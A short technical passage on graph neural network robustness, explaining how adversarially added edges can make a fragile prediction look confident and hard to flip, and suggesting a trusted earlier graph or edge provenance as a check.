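After an attacker adds four edges, the model is more confident than it was on the original graph, and reversing its new prediction would take four more edges with scores of 2. Confidence and budget still rise together, but both are now measured on the altered graph. Someone who measures only these two quantities would conclude that the prediction is fairly safe, but it is wrong, and the original prediction was fragile.

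The attacker's edges affect both the budget and the confidence, so measuring both does not solve the problem. A trusted earlier copy of the graph would help, because comparing the two versions would show a sharp change in a node's confidence after a few new edges, even if its predicted class stayed the same. Without such a copy, choosing which nodes to check requires evidence from outside the model, such as the age or origin of each edge.
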